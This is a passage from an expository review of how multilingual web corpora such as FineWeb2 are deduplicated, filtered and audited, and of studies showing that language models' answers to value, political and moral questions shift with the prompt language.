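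This method lets the filters influence the corpus twice, by removing pages and then by setting the weights of those that remain. Suppose the filters reject many of a language's forum threads because their lines are short, and most threads have no copies. The threads that pass will still get a weight of 1, because so many pages like them failed.

### How the weights change a source mix

This example uses an invented language with 2,000 crawled pages and leaves out filtering for simplicity. Every news story has four copies, every scripture page has ten and every boilerplate page has ninety, while forum threads have no duplicates. A hypothetical rehydration scheme repeats pages with four copies 8 times and pages with ten copies 5 times, and uses everything else once. The last column shows the same pages under the fixed weights from *K2-V2*.

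| Source | Crawled pages | Share of crawl | After deduplication | After rehydration | With fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 600 | 30% | 38% | 77% | 53% |
| Forums | 200 | 10% | 51% | 13% | 24% |
| Scripture | 300 | 15% | 8% | 10% | 18% |
| Boilerplate | 900 | 45% | 3% | Under 1% | 6% |

Deduplication turns forums from the smallest source into the largest, and rehydration reverses most of that. A smaller language could have exactly the same pages but a shifted U-shaped curve, so that pages with four copies get a weight of 3 and pages with ten copies get a weight of 1. The same rehydration rule would then make forums 29% of its corpus instead of 13%, and scripture 4% instead of 10%.

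Repeated passes through a small language's data multiply these weights. If a developer trains on the text six times, a page with a weight of 10 appears 60 times.

Any effect of deduplication on values is an inference, because these papers measured knowledge, reading and reasoning. None compared models' answers to moral or political questions with and without deduplication. Such a test would also need a fairly large training sample. Penedo and colleagues simulated a corpus of 20 trillion tokens in which every document appears 100 times. In a random sample of 1 billion tokens, nearly every document appeared only once, so the repetition would have little effect on a small model trained on that sample. In a sample of 1 trillion, most documents appeared several times.

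### Which repeated text survives

MinHash is good at removing extra copies of text that is copied verbatim, such as agency stories, login notices and the same Bible translation on several church websites. It is much less effective on rewritten text. Two translations of the Bible into one language share relatively few runs of five words, so both stay in the corpus. A paraphrased news story also stays, even if it makes the same argument in the same order as the original. So does a sermon that quotes a long passage, because MinHash compares whole pages.

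Translations also remain after deduplication, because their wording differs and FineWeb2 deduplicates each language separately. A sermon or advert published in fifty languages can therefore enter fifty corpora, and machine translation has made such pages easy to produce. In languages with little text online, one such page is a much larger share of the corpus than it is in English.

Deduplication can miss repeated conversations or remove distinct ones. If a thread grows by half between two crawls, the old and new versions have a similarity of about 0.67 and a 43% chance of matching, so the model may well train on the early posts twice. But if each page of a forum had one short post, adding 30 5-grams to the 150 from menus and rules, two pages with completely different posts would have a similarity of 0.71 and a 63% chance of matching. Chaining these matches could reduce much of the forum to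 a single post. A good extractor prevents this by removing the menus and rules before deduplication.

Repetition within a page is a separate problem. *Fine PT-PT Web* deletes repeated lines and lines with fewer than ten letters before applying the heuristic filters. In a test on one collection, this let 19% more pages pass, because those lines had been causing otherwise acceptable pages to fail. The ten-letter minimum presumably also deletes replies like "I agree".

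Rehydration can give extra weight to organised copying. Researchers have found examples in the multilingual corpus CulturaX of articles that a government scripted for dozens of newspapers. Such an article looks like any other syndicated story. Deduplication reduces it to one copy, but rehydration could then repeat it several times if its cluster of duplicates is of moderate size.

### Agreement between corpora

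Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, use duplication between corpora as a test of quality. They combined existing web corpora in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, applied their own filters and ran MinHash on runs of five characters, which avoids the need for a word splitter. Their "matched" subset contains only pages that appear in at least two of the corpora. They reason that a page is more likely to be good if several teams with different filters kept it. The method needs almost no extra computing, because anyone who combines corpora has to deduplicate them anyway.

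They trained models with 1.46 billion parameters on about 29 billion tokens from each selection:

| Language | Best single corpus | All corpora, deduplicated | Matched pages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 15.4% | 15.3% | 16.1% |
| Hindi | 8.0% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Turkish | 19.4% | 20.3% | 20.4% |

The matched pages did better than the best single corpus in every language. But in Hindi and Turkish, combining the corpora without matching did about as well. Only the Arabic results suggest that agreement itself helped. The matched pages in Arabic also did better than FineWeb2-HQ, which relies on a quality classifier.

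The votes are less independent than the theory requires. Most of the corpora come from Common Crawl, so a page that stays online through many crawls has more chances to appear in several of them. CulturaX was partly built from mC4, yet each counts as a separate vote. Pages found only in those two account for 9.2 billion of the 54.1 billion tokens in the Arabic matched subset, and for these pages the second vote nearly duplicates the first. In the Hindi source list, the verified and unverified parts of one corpus appear as separate sources.

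Selecting pages by agreement between corpora also disadvantages text that only one team looked for. ArabicWeb24, a corpus made specifically for Arabic, was the best single source, but only about 28% of its pages had a match in another corpus, compared with roughly half for CulturaX, mC4 and FineWeb2. Fewer than 1% of the documents from a collection of Arabic PDFs had a match. Alrashed and Orabona acknowledge that a page found in only one corpus may still be good, and suggest giving better corpora more votes.

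Informal writing may have the same disadvantage. Alrashed and Orabona let through Arabic pages whose lines end without punctuation, because this is common in informal text. But such a page enters the matched subset only if at least two of the original corpora kept it, and their filters may have been stricter.

The paper suggests that matching does not favour particular kinds of content, because the Arabic text covers a wide range of subjects. News makes up 14.1% of it, and a category of sensitive subjects, which includes a lot of religion and politics, makes up 8.5%. But these figures describe the full deduplicated collection, before matching removed about 70% of the text, so they don't show whether matching changed the mix of subjects. The released corpus has a subject label for each document, so anyone could compare the subjects before and after matching.

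## What have audits found in the finished corpora?

An audit of a finished corpus examines the pages that remain after language identification, filtering and deduplication. It can describe the text from which a model learns each language, but it rarely shows why the corpus contains that text. If half of a language's corpus is scripture, half of the language's web text may be scripture, or the pipeline may have removed most of the other text.

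### Reading samples by hand

The first large audit had the more basic aim of finding out whether the text was usable at all. For *Quality at a Glance*, Caswell, Kreutzer and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers who between them knew about 70 languages well. The volunteers checked 205 corpora, each containing the text labeled as one language in a large web dataset. They read about 100 random lines from each corpus and marked every line as correct, in the wrong language or not language at all. They found no correct lines in at least 15 corpora, and fewer than half the lines were correct in 87. A separate check of the labels found 83 wrong or nonstandard language codes. Of these, 48 were codes for sign languages, attached to text that was mostly ordinary English or Spanish.

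Three of the five datasets consisted of sentences paired with translations, where a bad translation also counted as an error. The other two, mC4 and OSCAR, contain ordinary text and did better:

| Corpus | Correct lines, counting every language equally | Correct lines, weighted by amount of text |
|---|---|---|
| mC4 | 72% | 93% |
| OSCAR | 87% | 99% |

The gap between the two columns helps explain why developers hadn't noticed the problem. The eight largest languages in mC4 make up 63% of its sentences, and their text was nearly perfect. In the smaller languages, the volunteers found that much of the text labeled Shona was Kinyarwanda and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana.

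Wrong labels like these come entirely from the pipeline. The lines containing no real language came from the web, but the filters should have removed them.

Later corpora seem to be much better in this respect. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), native or fluent speakers of 23 languages read an average of 348 documents per language. They found little text in the wrong language, except in the Bosnian corpus, which was mostly Serbian, and the Asturian one, which often contained Spanish. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of languages, because the developers chose ones for which they could find readers, while the earlier audit had sought out the smallest corpora. FineWeb2's own check of Gilaki and Moroccan Arabic found that most of the text was still in other languages after filtering, which suggests that the problem persists for some languages.

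### Scripture and encyclopedias

Text in the right language can still come from a very narrow range of sources. Penedo and colleagues tallied the source websites of documents in FineWeb2's smaller corpora and labelled the most common ones by hand. Their list had about 40 Bible-related sites and four belonging to Wikipedia and its sister projects. FineWeb2 has a separate corpus for each of its 1,868 language-script pairs, so Serbian in Cyrillic and Serbian in Latin script count as two. In 1,320 of these corpora, more than half of the documents came from the listed sites. Most of this was Bible text, and Wikipedia made up only a small part of most corpora.

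Only 474 of the 1,868 corpora have more than 1,000 documents, and some have fewer than 20. The finding is therefore mainly about languages that a commercial chatbot would barely support, and it doesn't show that 70% of FineWeb2's text is religious or encyclopedic. But the method probably misses some religious text, because it would count a sermon on a parish website as neither Bible nor Wikipedia.

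The count alone doesn't show whether these languages have little else online or whether language identification recognised scripture more readily than other text, because both would produce the same finished corpus. A better pipeline could have produced a more varied corpus if the software failed to recognise a busy forum in the language, for example, but not if a translation of the New Testament is the only long text online in that language.

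### State media in 114 languages

News from governments is easier to trace because it mostly comes from known web addresses. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, started from State Media Monitor, a database that rates how much control governments have over news outlets. They used a language model to suggest web addresses for each outlet and checked them by hand. They then extracted every page on those sites from FineWeb and FineWeb2, which gave them 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

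The database has seven levels of control. Li and colleagues merged the top three into "controlled", which includes Russia's RT, and the other four into "independent", which includes public broadcasters such as the BBC. These are some of the results for FineWeb2:

| Language | Pages in the corpus | Share from state media | Controlled, as a share of state media | Independent, as a share of state media |
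|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 59% | 0% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 60% | 2% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 3% | 97% |
| Bosnian | 21.2 million | 4.8% | 93% | 7% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94% | 4% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 75% | 25% |

The last two columns don't always add up to 100% because some outlets have no rating. The corpus has far more state media pages in Chinese than in Uyghur, but it also has hundreds of millions of other Chinese pages. State media's share is high in Uyghur because the corpus contains so few other Uyghur pages.

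A high share of state media in a corpus also doesn't mean that the speakers' own government wrote it. The audit's country totals include only 323 pages from Nigerian state outlets in languages other than English, but the Hausa corpus has about 40,000 state media pages. Most of them presumably come from European public broadcasters, since the database also covers those of Britain, France and Germany, which it rates as independent. Some of the Uyghur text rated "controlled" may be critical of the Chinese government. Radio Free Asia has long published in Uyghur, and in 2025 the database moved its overseer, the US Agency for Global Media, from independent to controlled.

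The language identifier seems to have put a large amount of Serbian government news into the corpus from which a model would learn Bosnian. State media make up 4.8% of that corpus, or about a million pages, but Bosnia's own state outlets have only 93,000 non-English pages in the whole collection. At least nine tenths of the state media in the Bosnian corpus must therefore come from other countries. Serbia is the likely source, because its outlets have 991,000 non-English pages in the collection, and at most about 255,000 of them are in the two corpora labelled Serbian.

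For most languages, this kind of calculation doesn't show how much of state media's share comes from the pipeline and how much from the web itself. Li and colleagues examined only the pages that FineWeb2 had kept. If its filters keep edited news more often than forum threads, state media has a larger share of the finished corpus than of the crawl. The audit also misses government articles that appear on ordinary newspapers' websites, so the real shares could be higher.

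The content of these pages can differ sharply by country. English FineWeb has 8.26 million pages from Russian state outlets and 160,000 from Ukrainian ones. On Crimea, the Russian pages typically state that it rejoined Russia, while the Ukrainian pages describe an illegal annexation. There is also plenty of other English reporting on Crimea, so this imbalance needn't carry over to a model's answers. But such text can affect models. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Waight and colleagues in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

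### Publishers that block crawlers

A page can also be missing from a corpus because its publisher has told crawlers not to collect it, so it never reaches the filters.

In the English crawls, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. This looks like a flood of propaganda, but state media as a whole shrank over the same period. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives each group's share of all English pages:

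| | Mid-2013 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State media, as a share of English pages | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets, as a share of state media | 39% | 93% |
| Controlled outlets, as a share of English pages | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets, as a share of English pages | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets therefore gained little ground in English as a whole, while independent ones almost disappeared. The change came in two steps. In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled, while the number of independent pages stayed about the same. In 2024 the number of independent pages fell to a fraction of its earlier level, while the number of controlled pages changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute the 2024 drop to publishers opting out of crawling, but they infer this from the page counts and don't report checking individual sites' settings.

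Part of the rise also depends on the labels. The audit applies the 2025 ratings to every year, so it counts Voice of America as controlled even in 2013. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%.

The loss of independent broadcasters by itself probably matters little for English, since state media is only about one English page in 500, but it could matter much more in other languages. Public broadcasters supply about one page in thirteen in Nynorsk and one in fifteen in Māori and Scottish Gaelic, and a single decision to block crawlers could remove most of that text from future crawls. FineWeb2 ends in April 2024, too early to show much of this effect. Some developers also apply opt-outs to text that crawlers collected years ago, as *Apertus* did. If other languages follow the English pattern, that policy would remove more text from independent broadcasters than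 from controlled ones.

Deduplication also differs between English and other languages. Developers deduplicated English FineWeb one crawl at a time, so its 79 million state media pages come from 21 million different addresses. In FineWeb2, which covers other languages, 39 million state media pages come from 37 million addresses. Before any rehydration, a model would therefore train on the average English state media article nearly four times and the average one in another language about once.

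### Six European languages under one pipeline

Comparing languages processed by the same pipeline is one way to isolate the effect of the web. In *PROPELLA-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to label documents on 18 properties, including writing quality, educational value, content type and the country a page is relevant to. They used the models to label 1.6 billion FineWeb2 pages in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish.

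Pages in the six languages differed most in commercial bias (how far marketing shapes the text) and information density (how much of the text is substance rather than repetition). They differed less in educational value and the amount of reasoning they contained. Idahl and colleagues think these differences probably reflect what is on each language's web, because all the pages went through the same pipeline.

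FineWeb2's pipeline adapts its thresholds, filter limits and rehydration weights to each language. Even a shared rule, such as one against short lines, would remove more online shops in a language where shops mostly publish lists than in one where they write long descriptions.

In the same study, Idahl and colleagues also compared four collections of German text, and the results support this doubt. HPLT 3.0 had more fragments and damaged documents than FineWeb2. Both consist of German web pages, so the most obvious reason is different curation. The largest difference was between FineWeb2, where the model rated 2.4% of documents as excellent, and a collection of PDF files, where it rated 21.4% as excellent. That difference has more to do with what people publish as PDFs than with filtering.

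The labels are another source of uncertainty. Idahl and colleagues tested their models against labels from a larger language model, Gemini-3-Pro, rather than human judgments. They acknowledge that such models can be less reliable in some languages than in others. If the labelling model detects marketing more readily in German than in Finnish, the German web would appear more commercial even if the two were equally so.

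### Machine-translated and AI-written pages

A page can be in the right language and come from an ordinary website, yet not have been written by a speaker of that language. *Quality at a Glance* had no category for such text and recommended that future audits measure it.

*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) found 6.4 billion sentences, in 90 languages, that appeared in more than one language in web text collected by Common Crawl between December 2017 and February 2020. A translated sentence existed in 4.0 languages on average in the ten languages with the most text, compared with 8.6 in the ten with the least. An automatic measure of translation quality averaged 74.5 for sentences that existed in two languages and 68.3 for those in eight or more, which suggests that software produced most of the widely translated ones.

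Thompson and colleagues found that 57% of translated sentences exist in three or more languages. People sometimes misquote this figure as the share of the web that is machine-translated. Only 9.4% of all English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had any translation. The study concludes that machine translation makes up a large part of the web in smaller languages, but this is an extrapolation for the smallest 36, because the researchers had no total sentence counts for them.

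The topics of the translated text are more relevant to values. Linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of the sentences found in two languages and 40.1% of those found in eight or more. Religion rose from 3.4% to 5.4%, and news fell from 12.2% to 9.5%. The researchers searched the web for 100 of the widely translated opinion sentences and found that most came from low-effort articles about things like deciding to be happy or being taken more seriously at work. The articles seemed to have been written in English to earn advertising money. An audit that counted genres might class a Yoruba translation of such an article as personal writing, although its advice came from an English-language content site.

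*MameLoshnLM* (2026) counted machine-translated documents more directly in the Yiddish part of mC4, using web addresses to spot sites that software had translated into many languages. By this count, machine translation probably produced 29.8% of the documents or more, while a further 21.9% are Hebrew mislabelled as Yiddish. Over half of the corpus therefore contains no original Yiddish writing. The translations were already on the web, while the Hebrew was included because the language identifier made an error.

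Common Crawl may increase the amount of translated text, though, because it finds pages by following links, and multilingual sites link their language versions to one another. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that this could make translations easier to find than other new pages.

Rules that recognise common translation plug-ins catch many machine translations, but the rest are harder to filter out. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) reports that detectors trained on one subject area or translation system often fail on others, particularly in low-resource languages. Human readers can also disagree. When two Czech readers checked text for *HPLT 3.0*, one marked 34% of it as unnatural, a category that includes very obvious machine translation, and the other marked 1%.

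Some developers now add translations on purpose. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a collection of translated training text in 36 languages, meant to supplement the limited supply of web pages in smaller languages. It cites studies of Basque and Indian languages in which models trained on translations did about as well as those trained on original text. The studies used standard tests of language understanding, which wouldn't show whether the Basque model had picked up the opinions of Basque speakers or of the people whose articles were translated.

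Text written by language models has become a bigger concern since 2022. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the detectors' known error rates. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The figure was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. They didn't give estimates for individual languages or count machine translation separately, so their figures can't update Thompson and colleagues' results.

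AI text was also more common on some kinds of site. It appeared on 29.5% of .com pages but 5.8% of .gov pages, and on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, which include small businesses, local groups and personal homepages. Filtering out AI text would therefore increase the share of a corpus that comes from official sites. Keeping it would retain many small websites, but fewer of them would be written entirely by their owners. FineWeb2 ends before most of the growth in AI text, so audits of it provide little evidence about corpora built from recent crawls.

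### Comparing kept pages with removed pages

All of these audits could separate the pipeline from the web more clearly if they also examined the pages that the pipeline removed. For any kind of source,

share before filtering = q × K + (1 − q) × R

where q is the share of all pages that the filters keep, K is the source's share of the kept pages and R is its share of the removed pages. Suppose that a pipeline keeps 40% of a language's pages and that 30% of the kept pages are religious. The original share depends on what it removed:

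| Religious share of removed pages | Religious share before filtering | Religious share after filtering | Effect of the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 30% | Doubles the share |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | None |
| 50% | 42% | 30% | Lowers the share |

An audit of the finished corpus would find 30% in all three cases. Many removed pages are spam or in another language, so native speakers would have to set those aside before making the comparison. Otherwise, English pages removed from a Dagbani corpus would count as lost Dagbani writing.

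Anyone could apply the list of Bible sites, the list of state media sites or Idahl and colleagues' labelling model to both FineWeb2 and the unfiltered version that Penedo and colleagues released. Comparing the results would measure the effect of the heuristic filters and word lists. The unfiltered version already lacks the pages that fell below the language threshold, so testing whether language identification favours scripture requires the raw crawl. The raw crawl lacks pages from broadcasters that block crawlers, so researchers would have to count those pages on the broadcasters' own sites.

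## Do models express different values in different languages?

The audits describe models' training data. To test whether that data affects models' answers, researchers ask a model the same moral and political questions in several languages. In 2023, Arora and colleagues tested multilingual models for cultural differences in values, and Hämmerl and colleagues tested them for differences in moral norms. Most recent studies find that answers change with the language, though they differ on how much. The changes seldom bring a model's answers closer to the views of the language's speakers.

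### Surveys, dilemmas and open questions

Many studies take their questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about religion, family, work and politics since 1981. Its attraction is that the human answers already exist. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, used 101 of its questions and left out those that make no sense for a machine, such as how healthy it feels. They measured the distance d between a model's answer and the spread of human answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then calculated

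movement towards local opinion = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

B is the model's answer in English, R is its answer in another language, and H is the set of answers from people interviewed in that language. If the model's English answer is 0.40 away from Arabic speakers' answers and its Arabic answer is 0.35 away, the Arabic answer is 0.05 closer to theirs. A separate measure, d(R, B), gives the size of the change between the model's two answers, because an answer can change a lot without getting closer to anyone's.

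Other studies use political tests such as the Political Compass, which has 62 statements and places a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Some use statements about current policy from voting advice applications, which match voters with parties. These tests can show which way a model leans when it is tested in French, for example, but not whether French speakers lean the same way.

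*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) uses moral dilemmas, which force a choice between values. It takes 847 from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly and adapts another 1,048 from a Chinese collection. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model's answer condemned the parents when the story was in English and sided with them when it was in Chinese.

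Open-ended questions are closest to how people use chatbots, but a judge has to score the replies, as GPT-3.5 did for *Multilingual != Multicultural*. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) tested how accurately models judge values and found that GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by 26 percentage points between its best and worst languages when the prompt contained only definitions. More detailed scoring instructions narrowed the gap for some models. If 80% of replies in each of two languages support legal abortion, but the judge is right 95% of the time in one language and 75% in the other, the judge's errors alone would make measured support 77% in the first language and 65% in the second.

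### Translation, answer format and refusals

A translated statement can be stronger or weaker than the original, in which case the model is answering a different question. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, checked for this by giving five models the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French, first in the official translations and then in new machine translations. The new Spanish version worded 55 of the 62 statements differently. With the official translations, 13 differences between languages held up when the researchers varied which statements they counted. Twelve of these also held up with the new translations, in the same direction. But some individual results changed with the wording. On the economic axis, the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 was 0.3 points further left in Spanish than in French with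 the official wording, and 1.1 points further right with the new one.

Averages can also hide differences between individual questions. *Lost in Translation* (2026) follows one test item about whether an elderly woman needs help with her smartphone. In English, all three models strongly preferred the stereotyped answer. When the item was translated into seven other languages, the preference held in some and reversed in others, and the pattern varied by model. Over many such items, the reversals partly cancel out, so a model can have a low average bias score in a language because it prefers the stereotyped answer on some items and the opposite answer on others.

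The way a model's answers are collected can matter as much as the language. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compares small models with survey respondents by the mean squared difference between their answers. The US and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran 0.069. A Mistral model that explained its reasoning before answering was 0.022 from Americans when its answers were sampled repeatedly, about as far as one Western country is from another. When the same model always picked the most likely next word, the distance rose to 0.188, nearly three times the distance between Germany and Iran.

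Even in the good result, Mistral's answers resembled people's less than they seemed to. People who give a particular answer to one question tend to give particular answers to others, and Libovický compared these links across the whole questionnaire. Mistral's answers were linked much more strongly than people's. Its pattern of links also differed more from the American pattern than the patterns of any two countries he compared differed from each other.

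Refusals can skew comparisons between languages because they remove answers unevenly. In the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gave a usable answer to nearly every question when only the language changed, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 85%. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals were in Arabic. Suppose a model gives liberal answers to seven of ten questions in English. If it has the same opinions in Arabic but refuses three of those seven questions, the liberal share of its answers falls from 70% to 57%.

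The language effect still seems to be more than noise. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, gave the same simulated people a questionnaire in two languages. The average answer to an item differed between languages by 0.26 points on the rating scale, about five times the variation between repeated runs. The items stayed in much the same order in both, with a correlation of 0.89.

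### Answers move, but seldom towards local opinion

Wedgwood and colleagues tested four large models in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. In one condition they changed only the language of the question. In another they also named a country and asked the model to predict how someone from there would answer.

| Model | Change from the English answer (language only) | Movement towards local opinion (language only) | Movement towards local opinion (prediction) |
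|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.012 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 | 0.034 |

Changing the language moved the answers by more than a tenth of the scale, but it left three of the four models slightly further from local opinion than they were in English. The models came closer when the researchers asked them to predict local opinion, so they had some information about it. They did best on religion and worst on trust in institutions and democracy. The study has only one response for each combination of model, question and prompt, so some of the movement could be ordinary variation between runs.

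Models built for a particular language did no better overall. Jais, an Arabic-focused model, moved slightly away from local opinion when predicting the answers of Egyptians, Jordanians and Moroccans, while all four general models moved towards it. But Jais is far smaller than the others, so this is weak evidence about whether Arabic training text helps.

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, reached a similar result for the Middle East and North Africa. They asked 26 models 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index and compared the answers with those of people in 16 countries. They scored each answer as

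closeness = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| ÷ length of the scale

Switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered closeness by 0.05 on average. Nearly every model got worse, including those designed for Arabic. Zahraei and colleagues acknowledge that either weaker command of these languages or weaker cultural understanding could explain the drop.

Better language skills don't reliably bring a model closer to local values. *Multilingual != Multicultural* compares three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. It measures how well a model matches local values by correlating support for each topic in the model's replies with support in the population. Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills matched local values better in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this held only in English.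 In Dutch, the more skilled OpenAI models matched local values less well, and in Danish and Portuguese there was no significant relationship.

A model's consistency was a better predictor than its language skills of how closely its values matched a population's. When the researchers varied the prompts, the models' positions were much less stable than those of resampled survey respondents, especially outside English. The best match with any population was only about 0.4, where 1 would be perfect. Models may therefore seem to lack local values partly because they lack stable positions of any kind.

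The same study tested whether models lean towards American values. Danish and Dutch are useful here because each is spoken mainly in one country. If values come from pretraining text, Danish prompts should produce Danish values, and if they come from post-training, which is mostly in English, the answers should look more American. Five of the six models were closer to American than to local values when prompted in Dutch, three in Danish, and none in Portuguese. These models are old by now, but Wedgwood and colleagues found the same gap between speaking a language and sharing its speakers' opinions in newer ones.

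### Political positions in five languages

The Political Compass results show how much a ranking of models can depend on language. This table gives the changes from English that Levy Yeyati and colleagues measured with the official translations. Positive numbers mean a move to the right or towards authoritarian positions.

| Model | Economic, Spanish | Economic, French | Social, Spanish | Social, French |
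|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | −0.1 | −0.9 | −1.5 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.1 | −1.7 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Mistral Large | −1.7 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

Every model was left of centre in every language, but four or five of the ten possible pairs of models swapped order on the left-right scale when the language changed from English to Spanish or French. Some of these pairs were almost tied in English.

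Levy Yeyati and colleagues stress that the five models don't all shift in the same direction, but most of the disagreement comes from GPT-3.5, the oldest. The other four all gave more libertarian answers in Spanish and French than in English, and did so again with the machine translations. Some of these shifts are small, and four models are not many. Still, one would expect models from three companies to shift in the same direction if they had learned from similar web text, or if the companies had post-trained them in similar ways.

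Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found much smaller differences. They tested 15 models on 239 statements from European voting advice applications in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. They varied the wording, sampled each answer 30 times and dropped nine models whose answers depended too much on the phrasing. In the remaining six, the overall political lean did not differ significantly between English and any other language. On single issues, the clearest exception was the environment, where answers were more pro-environment in German, Italian and Spanish than in English.

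The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look because they scored answers differently. The Political Compass score depends on how strongly a model agrees, while Weeber and colleagues recorded only whether it agreed. A model that changes from "agree" to "strongly agree" in French therefore gets a different score in the first study but not in the second. Dropping the unstable models probably also removed some of the largest differences.

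*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) scores models in Chinese and English on Hofstede's cultural dimensions, a set of scales that social scientists use to compare countries. GPT and DeepSeek models scored differently in the two languages on a few dimensions, such as long-term orientation, but most of the differences in the study were not statistically significant.

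### Moral verdicts and the language of reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning need not be in the user's language. Li and colleagues separated the two by testing nine models on all four combinations: an English or Chinese story, with English or Chinese reasoning. They measured how often a model judged that the person telling the story had done wrong. For the effect of reasoning language, they averaged the change over both story languages:

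effect = ½ × ( |Y(EN, CN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(CN, EN)| )

On the Reddit stories, changing the language of the reasoning shifted the percentage of "wrong" verdicts by 7.2 points on average, and changing the language of the story shifted it by 3.5. The ratio between these shifts was almost the same for the Chinese stories, and it held up when the researchers replaced the original translations with Google's.

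Models were generally more lenient in Chinese, but the considerations associated with harsher or milder verdicts, such as harm or loyalty, kept nearly the same order of importance in every combination. Li and colleagues conclude that the models apply the same priorities less strictly in Chinese. The models may instead deliberate less, since the Chinese reasoning was only about a quarter as long and shorter reasoning was associated with milder verdicts. Li and colleagues also instructed the model to think as a native speaker, which may have prompted it to play a role.

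Two other models in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini, did not reason in Chinese even when told to. English may therefore influence the verdict such a model gives in a Chinese chat more than the user would expect.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, also found that verdicts vary more than the reasoning behind them. They tested 13 open models in six languages. On dilemmas that people had judged separately in each language, the models matched the local majority best in English, scoring 0.75 out of 1, and worst in Hindi, scoring 0.32. Yet in the best model's explanations, arguments about consequences were most common in every language except Hindi, where arguments about duty were most common.

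A low score in Hindi could mean that the model has un-Indian values or that it reads Hindi badly. The same ambiguity affects the results in *Same Values, Different Languages?* by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026). They wrote dilemmas around 12 values that they consider rooted in Chinese culture, such as harmony and patriotism, using topics from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Mistral-7B, a small model trained mainly on English, scored 91.4 for support of these values in Russian, 88.1 in English and 63.6 in Chinese. If Chinese text had taught it Chinese values, the Chinese score should have been among the highest. The scores of two Qwen models, which are stronger in Chinese, varied much less across the six languages.

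### Local text and transfer from English

Apart from curation, the most obvious explanation is that people write different things in different languages. Danes and Americans disagree about abortion, and an even-handed pipeline would preserve that disagreement. The amount of text also matters. Libovický cites Kazemi and colleagues (2024), who linked 44% of GPT-4o's ability to reflect a society's values to how much digital material exists in that society's main language.

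Text in a single language can also cover several societies unequally. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag pages from CulturaX by the place they describe. Among Portuguese pages with cultural content and an identifiable place, 74% were about Brazil and 11% about Portugal. Among the Spanish pages, 32% were about Spain and 13% about Mexico, though Mexico has far more people. The Arabic pages were more spread out, with 19% about Egypt and 11% about Saudi Arabia. CulturaX had already been filtered, so these figures reflect both what was on the web and what the filters kept.

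Such blending may explain why the models distinguished less between Arabic-speaking countries when prompted in Arabic than in English. When Zahraei and colleagues named a country in the prompt, the models gave the same answer for all 14 countries on 66.5% of questions in Arabic, compared with 46.5% in English, though the surveys show real differences between those countries.

Farid and colleagues tried to trace a model's moral reasoning back to its training data. They searched the public training data of OLMo 2, a mainly English model, for phrases that matched its responses. About 89% of the web pages matched to Chinese responses were in Chinese, and 85% of those matched to Spanish responses were in Spanish. These figures are less informative than they seem, because Chinese phrases naturally appear mostly on Chinese pages. Only about 3% of the words in English responses were copied from matching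 passages, and the researchers caution that a match doesn't show that a page caused the judgement.

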